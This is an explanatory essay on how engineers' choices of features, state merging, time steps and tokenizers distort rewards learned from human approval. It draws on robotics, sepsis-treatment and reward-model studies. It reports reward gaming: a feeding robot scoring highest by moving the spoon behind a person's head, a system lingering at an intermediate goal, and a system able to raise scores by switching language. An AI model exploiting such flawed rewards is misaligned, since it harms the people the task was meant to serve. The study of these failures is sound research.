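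Removing irrelevant features didn't fix the feeding task, because the misleading feature was relevant. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model received the difference in position, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, where a smaller signed difference also meant a smaller distance. The model therefore gave its highest scores to robots that moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Supplying the distance instead would have made this mistake harder to learn. Engineers who agree about what matters can therefore still produce different objectives if they encode it differently.

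Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Rater errors made results worse, and when a simulated rater got about 3% of the comparisons wrong, extra data even seemed to lower performance. Such errors can reveal how strongly people care, but they also add variation that the learned reward can fit using irrelevant features.

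The same study directly tests the first error, leaving out what people care about. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything relevant. When the researchers removed information about the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so it was necessary for learning the reward but not for feeding someone.

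Scratching was the hardest case. More data, a larger model, error-free comparisons and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Adding a feature, "scratched", that recorded whether the robot had just performed a proper scratch helped. To count as proper, the tool had to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from the last point of contact and press no harder than a maximum force. A patient might well disagree with an engineer about that maximum, but comparisons between runs cannot change it once it is built into the feature.

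A feature can also correlate with approval because it is a step toward what people want. Every approved delivery begins with collecting the supplies, so a reward model could learn to reward the collecting itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate goal, the system gets a higher average reward by staying there and never finishing.

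Tien and colleagues used computer-generated preferences and collected all the comparisons before training the robots. Collecting new comparisons as the behavior changed might have exposed the spinning arm early, and they suggest this as a possible remedy. Deleting irrelevant features works only if engineers already know which ones are irrelevant. It can also fail when the model can infer a deleted feature from the remaining ones, a familiar problem with protected attributes such as race.

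### Getting the features from people

Several methods are meant to make the objective depend less on the engineer's first guess at the features. They differ in how much of the feature list other people choose.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. It treats this reward as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind, and assumes she was likely to write one that led to good behavior there. Suppose she tested the hospital robot in empty corridors and gave collisions a weight of zero. Any other weight would have produced the same behavior in those tests, so the method treats the weight as unknown. A cautious robot will then avoid collisions, whereas ordinary training would have left the weight at zero. In its basic form, though, the method accounts for uncertainty only about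 weights. The engineer still chooses the features, so the method can't make the robot cautious about collisions unless she includes them.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let users add features to the list. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot checks whether any weights on its existing features would explain the push. If none do, it asks for "feature traces". The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network learns a function that falls steadily along each trace, from about 1 to about 0. The robot adds this function to its features and then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

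Twelve people taught three features each in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. The features they taught were much closer to those of expert teachers than to random ones. Rewards built on them were also more accurate than rewards that a standard method learned from expert demonstrations, even though the experts had used the physical robot. But all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. It remains open whether people can teach a feature they have only a vague sense of, such as comfort.

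Users of this method define a new feature, but only from inputs that engineers have chosen. Bobu and colleagues supplied the positions of the robot's joints and the objects in the scene, along with the orientation of the robot's hand. Given all these inputs at once, the network picked up accidental correlations, so the researchers trained each feature on positions only or on orientations only. Choosing which inputs to withhold was the same kind of decision that the method was meant to hand over to users. Users could not teach this robot that a patient is asleep by moving its arm, because none of its inputs depend on whether the patient is asleep.

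A less demanding approach is to ask people which features mattered to them. Peng and colleagues ask this alongside ordinary comparisons and treat any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. They then create new comparisons by swapping the values of the irrelevant features between the two options. If someone prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, perhaps its poison content, the method adds a preference for (0, 2) over (10, 1). In their experiments, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons without significantly increasing users' effort.

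In the hospital example, the method would settle the question that the nurse never answered. If she says she preferred run A because it was quieter, the method swaps the runs' times and records that she also prefers the quieter run when it is slower. She may have meant that, or she may have named only her main reason. Engineers still write the list of features, and they also decide that people don't care about features they don't mention, which is a substantial assumption to make about busy people.

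Two papers from 2026 present ways to find features that people care about but failed to convey. One of them, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), considers a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee but can't attend to everything. She may keep the cup upright every time while her distance from a laptop varies widely. Standard methods interpret this variation as indifference to the laptop. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight and an attention level, and the demonstrations reflect only their product. If attention is near zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well. When a feature varies widely, the robot therefore tells the person that it is uncertain about that feature and requests new demonstrations. This recovered the true reward significantly better than asking random questions did.

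However, a feature may also stay constant because nothing in the demonstrations ever changed it, like the number of collisions in an empty corridor, and the robot could mistake this for the demonstrator's careful control.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead of demonstrations. It starts with what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and chooses pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about improved the learned reward. But the researchers told the system which features people had neglected, so the study didn't test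 whether it could detect them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. There was a related problem in simulation, where the robot learned nothing about how to balance the neglected feature against the rest when answers addressed only that feature.

Both papers assume a list of candidate features and use a language model to judge which are relevant to the task. In the second paper, a feature the language model judges irrelevant starts with a weight close to zero, before anyone has answered a question. This moves part of the decision about what matters from the engineer to a model whose judgments of relevance come from pretraining. The engineer still limits what the reward can depend on by choosing the candidate features. For a kitchen demonstration in which a robot carried a knife, Merker and colleagues listed the distance to the stove, the distance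 to a cat, whether the blade pointed at the cat, and the distances to three irrelevant objects. The robot could ask how far to stay from the cat, but it could not have asked about a child who walked in, because none of its features represented a child.

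## Merging states and dividing time

A robot with no feature for children treats an empty kitchen and a kitchen with a child as the same situation. Engineers also merge situations on purpose, through state abstraction, because a system that treated every situation as unique could not apply a judgment from one situation to another. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of someone walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The walker's side-to-side position does not affect the best route, so recording only the distance to the exit is enough.

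Suppose the hospital's engineers do the same for a corridor 4 meters wide and 50 meters long. One state per square meter would give the robot 200 states. One state per meter of length gives it 50, and a nurse's rating of the robot in one square now counts for the whole strip of four. Merging the squares is worthwhile if people care only about how far along the corridor the robot is. But if the patients' rooms are all on the left and the nurses want the robot to keep right, no reward defined on the 50 states can express that preference.

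### When merging is safe

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the merging rules that researchers had proposed into five types, which differ in what two states must have in common to be merged. "Value" in the table means the expected sum of discounted rewards from that point on.

| What the states in a group must share | Is the best policy for the merged states also best in the real environment? |
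|---|---|
| The reward for each action, and the chance of moving to each group | Always |
| The value of each action under every policy | Always |
| The value of each action if the system acts optimally afterwards | Always |
| The best action and its value | Always |
| The best action only | Not always |

The rules run from strictest to loosest, and a grouping that satisfies one rule also satisfies every looser one. The loosest rule, which merges states that share a best action, can fail. For example, a fork might lead to two storerooms where the best action is to unload, but unloading is worth 10 in one and 1 in the other. If the engineer merges the rooms, both look equally good from the fork, and the robot has no reason to choose the better one. Walsh, Li and Littman describe a small grid world where this happens in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision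 process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) The loosest rule kept only the horizontal coordinate and led to a suboptimal policy. The next stricter rule kept both coordinates and led to an optimal policy, while still discarding two other variables.

All five rules depend on the reward. The strictest refers to it directly, and the others compare values or best actions, which nobody can work out without a reward. This isn't a problem in a game with a known score. But an engineer who wants to learn the reward from approval has to merge states before knowing the reward that determines which merges are safe, and those merges then limit which rewards the system can learn. Calculating the teaching risk doesn't help, because that also requires the true reward.

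Engineers who group states in advance are therefore predicting that people will judge everything in a group alike. Errors in this prediction are unusually hard to detect. If nurses approve of the robot on the right side of the corridor and disapprove of it on the left, the 50-state system records conflicting judgments of the same state, which its engineers may attribute to careless raters.

Some merging rules don't use a reward at all. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts a reward-based version with a reward-free one, which is based only on what determines the next state. The reward-free version avoids the circle, but it can discard differences that matter to people if they don't affect what happens next. For example, it could discard whether a patient is asleep, because that doesn't change where the robot will be a second later. The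 engineer also has to decide which variables count as relevant.

Exact matches are rare in practice, so engineers merge states that are nearly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much this can cost. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that, within each group, the optimal value of any given action varies by at most ε. With a discount factor of γ, the best policy for the merged states then falls short of the true best policy by at most

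2ε/(1 − γ)²

from any starting state. When γ is 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. An ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, while an ε of 0.05 gives a limit of 10, which is no limit at all. When γ is 0.99, the most a policy can be worth is 100, and the guarantee becomes meaningless once ε reaches 0.005. A patient system, which gives later rewards nearly full weight, thus needs states that are almost identical in value before this guarantee covers merging them. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the formula describes the worst case.

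Here ε refers to the true reward. Engineers who have only a reward learned on the merged states can't measure this ε, because the learned reward is by construction the same for every state in a group.

### One score for mixed cases

Suppose the hospital robot represents every closed door as the same state and has to decide whether to go in with its supplies. Going in is usually harmless, and people rate it +1, but they rate it −5 when a medical procedure is under way behind the door. Waiting outside counts as 0.

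In Abel's formal account, a merged state's reward is a weighted average of its members' rewards, with weights that add up to 1. For a reward learned from ratings, the weights are simply the shares of each kind of case among the ratings. If 90% of the rated cases are harmless, the learned score for going in is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4

This beats waiting, so the robot goes in. Now the hospital moves it to a surgical ward, where 40% of closed doors hide a procedure. The true average there is

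0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

The score remains +0.4, and the robot continues to enter. It should have stopped once more than one door in six was harmful.

More ratings of the same mix don't help. The learned score will typically differ from +0.4 by about 0.18 with 100 ratings and by about 0.018 with 10,000, so the extra ratings only make the developers surer of a number that is wrong for the surgical ward. New ratings from that ward would help, since they would lower the score to −1.4 and the robot would wait at every door, though that includes the 60% where going in does no harm. A robot that could tell the doors apart would average +0.6.

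Choices between two options hide the problem even more than ratings do, because a choice records which option a rater prefers but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose going in over waiting 73% of the time at a harmless door and less than 1% of the time at a harmful one. If 30% of the doors in the data were harmful, raters would still choose going in 51% of the time, and it would get a positive score even though its true average would be −0.8.

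A trained network can also merge states that its engineers kept apart. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a simple maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal indicating which of two goals at the far end is correct. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but it no longer needs to once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, because its location then reveals what the signal was. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, some agents slid from one path to the other, and performance dropped because those agents could no longer choose the correct goal. They treated being on the lower path after a green signal and being there after a purple one as the same state, which was harmless as long as nothing pushed them off their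 usual route.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its method gives more weight to differences between states that the agent visits often. If the agent's policy never leads it to a reward, all the states it visits look equally unrewarding, and the method may merge the entire task into one state. Walsh and colleagues similarly warn that the variables engineers choose using a small sample of tasks may not be sufficient for a rare task.

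The worry about recorded runs that never included a collision also applies to approval data when raters judge only what an early version of the system happened to do.

### When the person merges states

The robot at the closed doors couldn't represent a difference that people saw, but a system can also go wrong by representing a difference that the person doesn't see. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who wants a coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

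Standard methods for inferring rewards from behavior make the observer's mistake. They look for the reward that would make the person's actions sensible given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues instead have the learner consider pairs, each made up of a possible reward and a possible simplified picture of the world, and ask how well each pair explains what the person did. They also give a limit on how far apart the policies from the two approaches can be in true value:

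gap ≤ γ × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much the person's beliefs about what will happen next differ from the truth, at the state and action where they differ most. It ranges from 0 to 2. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit on the error is 90 times the mismatch, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. Thinking that an open door is locked gives a mismatch of 2, so this one false belief raises the limit to 180, which is too high to rule out even the largest possible error.

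To test whether such errors occur, the researchers simulated people like Alice in three small grid worlds. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred a pink goal but didn't realize that some blocks had passages through them. As a result, the person reached the pink goal in only one grid and settled for a yellow one in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the method that also inferred the person's picture of the world correctly inferred a preference for pink.

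A hundred participants then watched replays of the same routes and said which goal each person preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right. In the hardest case, 70% were right, which is still well above chance. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four data points. The instructions told participants that some people might not notice the passages and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but gives less evidence about whether they would think of it unprompted.

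The learner had similar help, because Rane and colleagues told it that the passages were the thing a person might overlook. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. In one of their examples of where the problem could arise, people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and a system might wrongly infer that they aren't interested. For the hospital robot, then, a more detailed representation isn't automatically more faithful to the nurse. If she never noticed that one run passed an occupied room, a system that records occupied rooms may attribute her approval of that run to something she didn't know about.

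### Letting a language model choose what to merge

Some researchers have let a language model choose which states to merge. In one such method, language-guided abstraction, software turns a robot's camera image into a written list of objects and their properties. The language model receives this list with the user's instruction, such as "throw away the can", and picks out what matters for the task. The software then blanks out everything else in the image, so scenes that differ only in the blanked-out objects become the same state for the robot. The robot learns to act in these simplified scenes by imitating demonstrations.

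Blanking out an object removes it from the input, so no demonstration can teach the robot to respond to it. This goes further than the approach in the previous section, where an irrelevant feature started with a weight near zero that a person's answers could still raise.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, added a way to detect bad merges. Their system looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ substantially even though the abstraction merges the two scenes. For example, a person might steer the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The system prompts GPT-4 to list unstated preferences that could explain the difference and to estimate how likely each one is. It then adopts the most likely, here "avoid electronics", and has GPT-4 choose the relevant objects again. If GPT-4's probabilities are too evenly spread,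 the system asks the person instead. After demonstrations with the drill, a real robot also avoided a laptop, which it hadn't encountered in training.

This is a direct test for aliasing, and a similar test could have helped the closed-door robot. But it works only if the demonstrations include both kinds of case and the software can describe the difference. Most failures on the real robot occurred because the software detected an object but couldn't describe it well.

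The new method tended to do better than the alternatives in nine simulated scenarios, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. Twelve people who tried the version that asks questions found that it took less effort and was less frustrating than editing a list of features by hand, and they rated its performance about the same.

For the nine scenarios, the researchers chose preferences that they expected GPT-4 to predict, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. The method therefore starts from GPT-4's predictions of what is typical. Someone with unusual preferences has to rely on GPT-4 to report that it is uncertain. It reported more uncertainty about personal matters, such as a user's favorite food, but a person can also have unusual preferences about things on which most people agree.

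### Cutting time into steps

Most of the methods described so far assume that a system observes, acts and observes again at regular intervals. Real events don't come in steps, so engineers have to divide time into them, and everything that happens within one step becomes a single state and a single action. According to *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment* (2023), the step length is often arbitrary and reflects either limits in the data or researchers' wish to simplify the analysis.

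Long time steps can hide the order of events and so confuse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 1:00, a doctor gives a drug at 1:30, and the pressure returns to normal by 2:00. A record with one entry for noon to 4:00 might contain an average blood pressure and a dose, but not show that the pressure fell before the dose and recovered after it. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, call the resulting error discretization bias. They describe it as a form of confounding, in which a model treats the reasons for an action as its effects, and warn that it can lead to harmful decisions.

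*Sequential Regressions for Continuous-Time Causal Inference with Treatment-Assigned-At-Visit Interventions* (2026) shows another way that dividing time into intervals can bias an estimate. Suppose the last interval in a study runs from month 6 to month 12. Someone who stops treatment in month 7 still counts as treated through month 12. If the treatment works, these people will have more cardiovascular events than those who continued, so the estimated risk under treatment will be too high. The bias generally grows with the length of the interval, because people who stop can be miscounted as treated for longer.

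### The sepsis studies

The best measurements of how such choices affect a learned policy come from research on sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree on the doses and timing. Researchers have therefore tried to learn a treatment policy from hospital records, using patient outcomes, such as survival or predicted risk of death, as the training signal rather than anyone's approval.

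A 2018 system called the "AI Clinician" popularized dividing each patient's stay into 4-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies in this area, including the AI Clinician study. Ten used only 4-hour steps, two used 1-hour steps, and one compared the two. One of the ten criticized 4-hour steps as possibly too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition.

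*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) compared these choices using the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients. The system chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was the fall in a patient's predicted odds of dying within 30 days, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers started with 1-hour steps and a state that included past treatment, then changed one choice at a time and counted how often the system recommended each combination.

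Leaving past treatment out of the state had the largest effect. Average recommended doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids, and the system recommended some vasopressor at every point in every stay. Lu and colleagues call treating patients at every step "an obviously harmful strategy". They think this happens because both treatments become dangerous as they build up. Without the treatment history, a patient who has received nothing and one who has already received too much can look the same to the system, so it may not learn to stop when treatment becomes excessive. All three earlier sepsis systems of this type had left the history out.

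Switching to 4-hour steps increased nonzero vasopressor recommendations by 40% and reduced the use of fluids alone by 34%. But the direction of the effect depended on the choice of neural network for summarizing the patient's history. With another, similar network, 4-hour steps mainly increased fluid use. The total rose by 20%, and recommendations of the maximum fluid dose more than doubled. Lu and colleagues found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

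Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the researchers retrained the same system from different random starting points, its vasopressor recommendations varied considerably, but the estimated quality of the policies was about the same. They kept the best of five attempts for each setting, so the 40% figure compares two selected policies and has no margin of error. Chance is less likely to explain the effect of leaving out past treatment, which was larger, went in the direction theory predicts, and was even more extreme with the other network.

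Lu and colleagues consider both step lengths defensible. With unlimited data, they would prefer shorter steps, because the state would then be closer to what the doctor knew when deciding. With limited data, shorter steps can make the learned policy unstable.

Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays to see whether one length gives better results, keeping the patients and procedure the same. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise. They couldn't try the policies on patients, so they estimated survival from about 2,750 stays set aside for testing, giving more weight to those in which doctors had acted much as the policy would have. To compare policies fairly, they converted each policy's actions to test it on records cut at other step lengths. The table gives the results for the more stable of their two training methods, with 95%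 confidence intervals. Survival under the doctors' own treatment was 94.1%.

| Step length in training | Estimated survival, tested on 1-hour records | Estimated survival, tested on 4-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 94.9% (92.7–96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3% (94.1–98.0) | 94.9% (92.7–96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6% (94.0–99.4) | 94.9% (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3% (91.6–96.4) | 94.4% (92.0–96.3) |

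All the intervals within each column overlap. The estimates also rest on less evidence than 2,750 stays would normally provide, because doctors rarely acted as the policies would have. On the 1-hour records, each estimate rests on the equivalent of about 26 to 50 stays. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of 1 or 2 hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the 4-hour policy has the highest estimate in the 1-hour column, though that estimate rests on the least evidence. A second estimation method gave much narrower intervals, but several of them don't contain their own estimates. The safest reading is that step length changes what the system recommends, and that these records can't establish which length is best for patients.

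### What carries over to approval

Because discounting applies at each step, step length can also change which outcomes the system prefers. Sun and Tang used a discount factor of 0.99 per step during training, regardless of step length. A reward that arrives after 80 hours therefore keeps about 45% of its weight with 1-hour steps and about 90% with 8-hour steps.

Suppose 90% of patients survive under one treatment plan and leave after 24 hours, while 96% survive under another and leave after 64 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 1-hour steps, the first plan is worth 90 × 0.99²⁴, or about 71, and the second is worth 96 × 0.99⁶⁴, or about 50. With 8-hour steps, the plans take 3 and 8 steps and are worth about 87 and 89. The system would therefore choose the faster plan with 1-hour steps and the plan that saves more lives with 8-hour steps. An engineer can prevent this by adjusting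 the discount factor to the step length, but must first notice that the two are connected.

The same arithmetic applies to a reward learned from approval whenever a system adds up discounted scores over time. The reason the sepsis system overtreated when its states left out past treatment also applies, because a score attached to a merged state covers all its members, whether the score came from survival records or from a nurse. Lu and colleagues' reward resembled a reward model in that it was itself the output of a trained model, which predicted the risk of death from an encoded summary of the patient's history.

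The dose figures don't carry over, because they come from one hospital database and one family of algorithms. A representation choice is also easier to check when the objective is based on outcomes rather than approval. A clinical trial could in principle establish which step length keeps more patients alive, even though the existing records can't. When the objective comes from approval, the only comparable test is to ask people about the cases that the representation has merged, and someone first has to suspect that those cases differ.

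Lu and colleagues also varied how much weight the reward gave long-term survival relative to a patient's condition at the end of the stay. They say these settings reflect "different subjective prioritization of patient health outcomes", but call the division of time "an implementation decision".

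## Dividing text into tokens

Engineers also have to divide text into tokens before a model can use it. They choose an algorithm, a vocabulary size and a sample of text, and the algorithm builds the vocabulary from the sample, so they don't choose the individual tokens. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly joins the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often.

Suppose the sample contains "her" ten times, "he" five times, "sir" four times and "xir" once. ("Xir" is a form of "xe", a pronoun some people use instead of "he" or "she".) The algorithm starts with single letters and counts how often each pair of letters appears side by side within a word.

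| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 15 | he |
| 2 | he + r | 10 | her |
| 3 | i + r | 5 | ir |
| 4 | s + ir | 4 | sir |

If the engineers stop here, "he", "her" and "sir" are single tokens, while "xir" remains split into "x" and "ir". A fifth step would make "xir" a single token too. If the sample had contained "xir" five times, the fourth step would have produced "xir" and left "sir" split in two. The algorithm takes no account of what a word means or how much it matters to anyone.

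The text samples used to build tokenizers come largely from the web, with odd results. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which probably came from an online shop's software. The same tokenizer splits the common Arabic word for "why" into separate letters. It splits the four-letter Bulgarian word into six tokens, more than one per letter, because it builds tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes.

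### The same sentence in different languages

Petrov and colleagues counted the tokens in 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports similar counts for newer tokenizers, using translated news. The table shows the number of tokens relative to English.

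| Tokenizer | French | Chinese | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Mistral | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Mistral, a French company, had the lowest figure for French, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the lowest for Chinese.

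Serval, whose company has developed its own French tokenizer, also tested the sample's effect directly. Raising the share of French from 0 to 25%, while keeping the algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of text fixed, cut the French ratio from about 1.82 to 1.17.

### From tokens to a score

A reward model normally uses its base model's tokenizer. It converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes its features from these embeddings. With the vocabulary above, the model has to derive the meaning of "xir" from "x" and "ir", and "ir" also occurs in many unrelated words.

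Token counts matter because engineers cap the length of the input. Liu and colleagues used a cap of 16,000 tokens. A conversation that takes up 12,000 tokens in English would fit, but with Llama 3's tokenizer, the same conversation in Hindi would take up about 31,600. If the software cuts off the end, the reward model receives only about the first half of the Hindi version. A warning near the end of the final response could then raise the English score but not the Hindi one. Two Hindi responses that differ only after the cut would give the model identical input, which is another case of aliasing.

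A token limit can leave most samples intact and still truncate mainly those in a few languages. But nobody appears to have measured how often truncation changes a reward model's output, and most chats are probably too short for it to matter.

### Rare pronouns

Splitting a word can also affect how well a model uses it. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) studied a tokenizer that splits "he", "she" and their other forms into 1.20 tokens on average, and rarer pronouns such as "xe" and "fae" into 1.87. They gave language models a statement of someone's pronouns, such as "Casey uses the pronouns he/him/his/himself", followed by a sentence with a pronoun missing. They checked whether the models gave the right pronoun the highest probability.

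The researchers also trained a model with 70 million parameters on Wikipedia biographies edited so that a tenth of the pronouns were forms of "xe". In one version they kept the ordinary tokens, and in others they gave each form of "xe" its own token.

| Version of the model | Correct for "he" | Correct for "she" | Correct for "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
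| Trained with ordinary tokens | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| Trained with whole-pronoun tokens | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Whole-pronoun tokens, training only the embeddings | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The ordinary and whole-pronoun versions were trained on the same biographies, so a difference in data can't explain the jump from 14.5% to 37.8%. Whole-pronoun tokens also improved the model's grammar, reducing how often it preferred ungrammatical phrases like "the xe" from 89% with ordinary tokens to 27%. The best result for "xe", 58.4%, came when "xe" made up half of the pronouns in the biographies.

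Scarce data still matters, because rarity caused the split and a new token is useless until the model has seen it in context. The fix can also lower accuracy for other pronouns, as when training only the embeddings reduced accuracy for "he" from 97% to 85%. Ovalle and colleagues accept this loss because the change helps the most disadvantaged group, and they say that the best trade-off depends on the stakeholders. Unusually, they openly present a vocabulary change as a choice about whose errors matter more.

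The experiment covered one family of rare pronouns and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It also tested language models, not reward models.

### Spelling, dialect and language in reward models

Reward models respond to differences in form that people would ignore. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, one model examined in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "love" a score of 4.34 or 4.31, depending on whether the token included a leading space.

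Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered prompts and responses in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, for example by swapping neighboring letters or adding spaces around punctuation. Across all the alterations, a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. The tokenizer is only one possible cause of this drop. Typos change the tokens, but some of the other alterations added distracting text, and paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points.

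Dialect also affects the accuracy of reward models. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues used validated rules to rewrite test conversations in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The 17 reward models they tested were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on the rewritten text, a statistically significant drop for 12 of them. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, one model scored a supportive reply that suggested seeing a vet above a bare refusal. When both replies were rewritten in African American Language, it scored the refusal higher.

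All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Results were mixed for human-written texts, and several models scored those in African American Language higher. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of African American Language in approval data explains part of the lower accuracy, but they did not test the tokenizers.

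The largest differences are between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The models usually ranked responses correctly in every language, but they gave higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. In one safety test, the same score cutoff accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

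The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how this can happen. Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, in the same language. Adding 5 points to the score of every Ukrainian response would leave the differences within those pairs unchanged, so the approval data provide almost no information about how Ukrainian scores should compare with English ones. That comparison has to depend on something else, such as the base model or the way it divides text. The shift is harmless when a system only chooses between Ukrainian responses, but it matters when developers apply one cutoff to all languages or when a system can raise its score by switching language.

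Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher in languages where the base model assigned the whole text a lower probability. They used totals because an average per token would have hidden the pattern. Text in an unfamiliar language has a lower total probability, but the tokenizer also cuts it into more pieces, and the two effects nearly cancel out in the average. Measures of uncertainty that don't depend on token probabilities showed the same link. Probability didn't fully explain the scores, because a text's language still helped to predict its score after the researchers had accounted for probability.

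None of these studies separates the tokenizer's effect from that of scarce data, and the two usually go together. Hindi and Arabic, for example, score higher than French and Spanish, but they are also scarcer on the web, and Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into more pieces. A clean test would be to train two reward models on the same text and the same comparisons with different tokenizers, but no such experiment seems to exist. *mR3* (2025) describes research on multilingual reward models in general as "highly limited". Researchers have firmly established that tokenizers treat languages and rare words unequally, but they have barely tested whether this changes the values a reward model learns from approval.

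### When two vocabularies don't match

Engineers face a more explicit choice when a language model and its reward model use different tokenizers. Usually the software turns the response back into text, and the reward model tokenizes it again. Some methods connect the two models more directly. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes one for language models that start from a row of blanks and fill in many at once. As the model generates text, the method calculates how each candidate token would change the reward and adjusts the candidates' probabilities accordingly.

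The method requires the reward model to have an embedding for every candidate token. For one language model, 45% of the vocabulary had no match in a Llama-based reward model, and 55% had no match in a Qwen-based one. The method gives each unmatched token an all-zero embedding, so the reward model provides no information about it.

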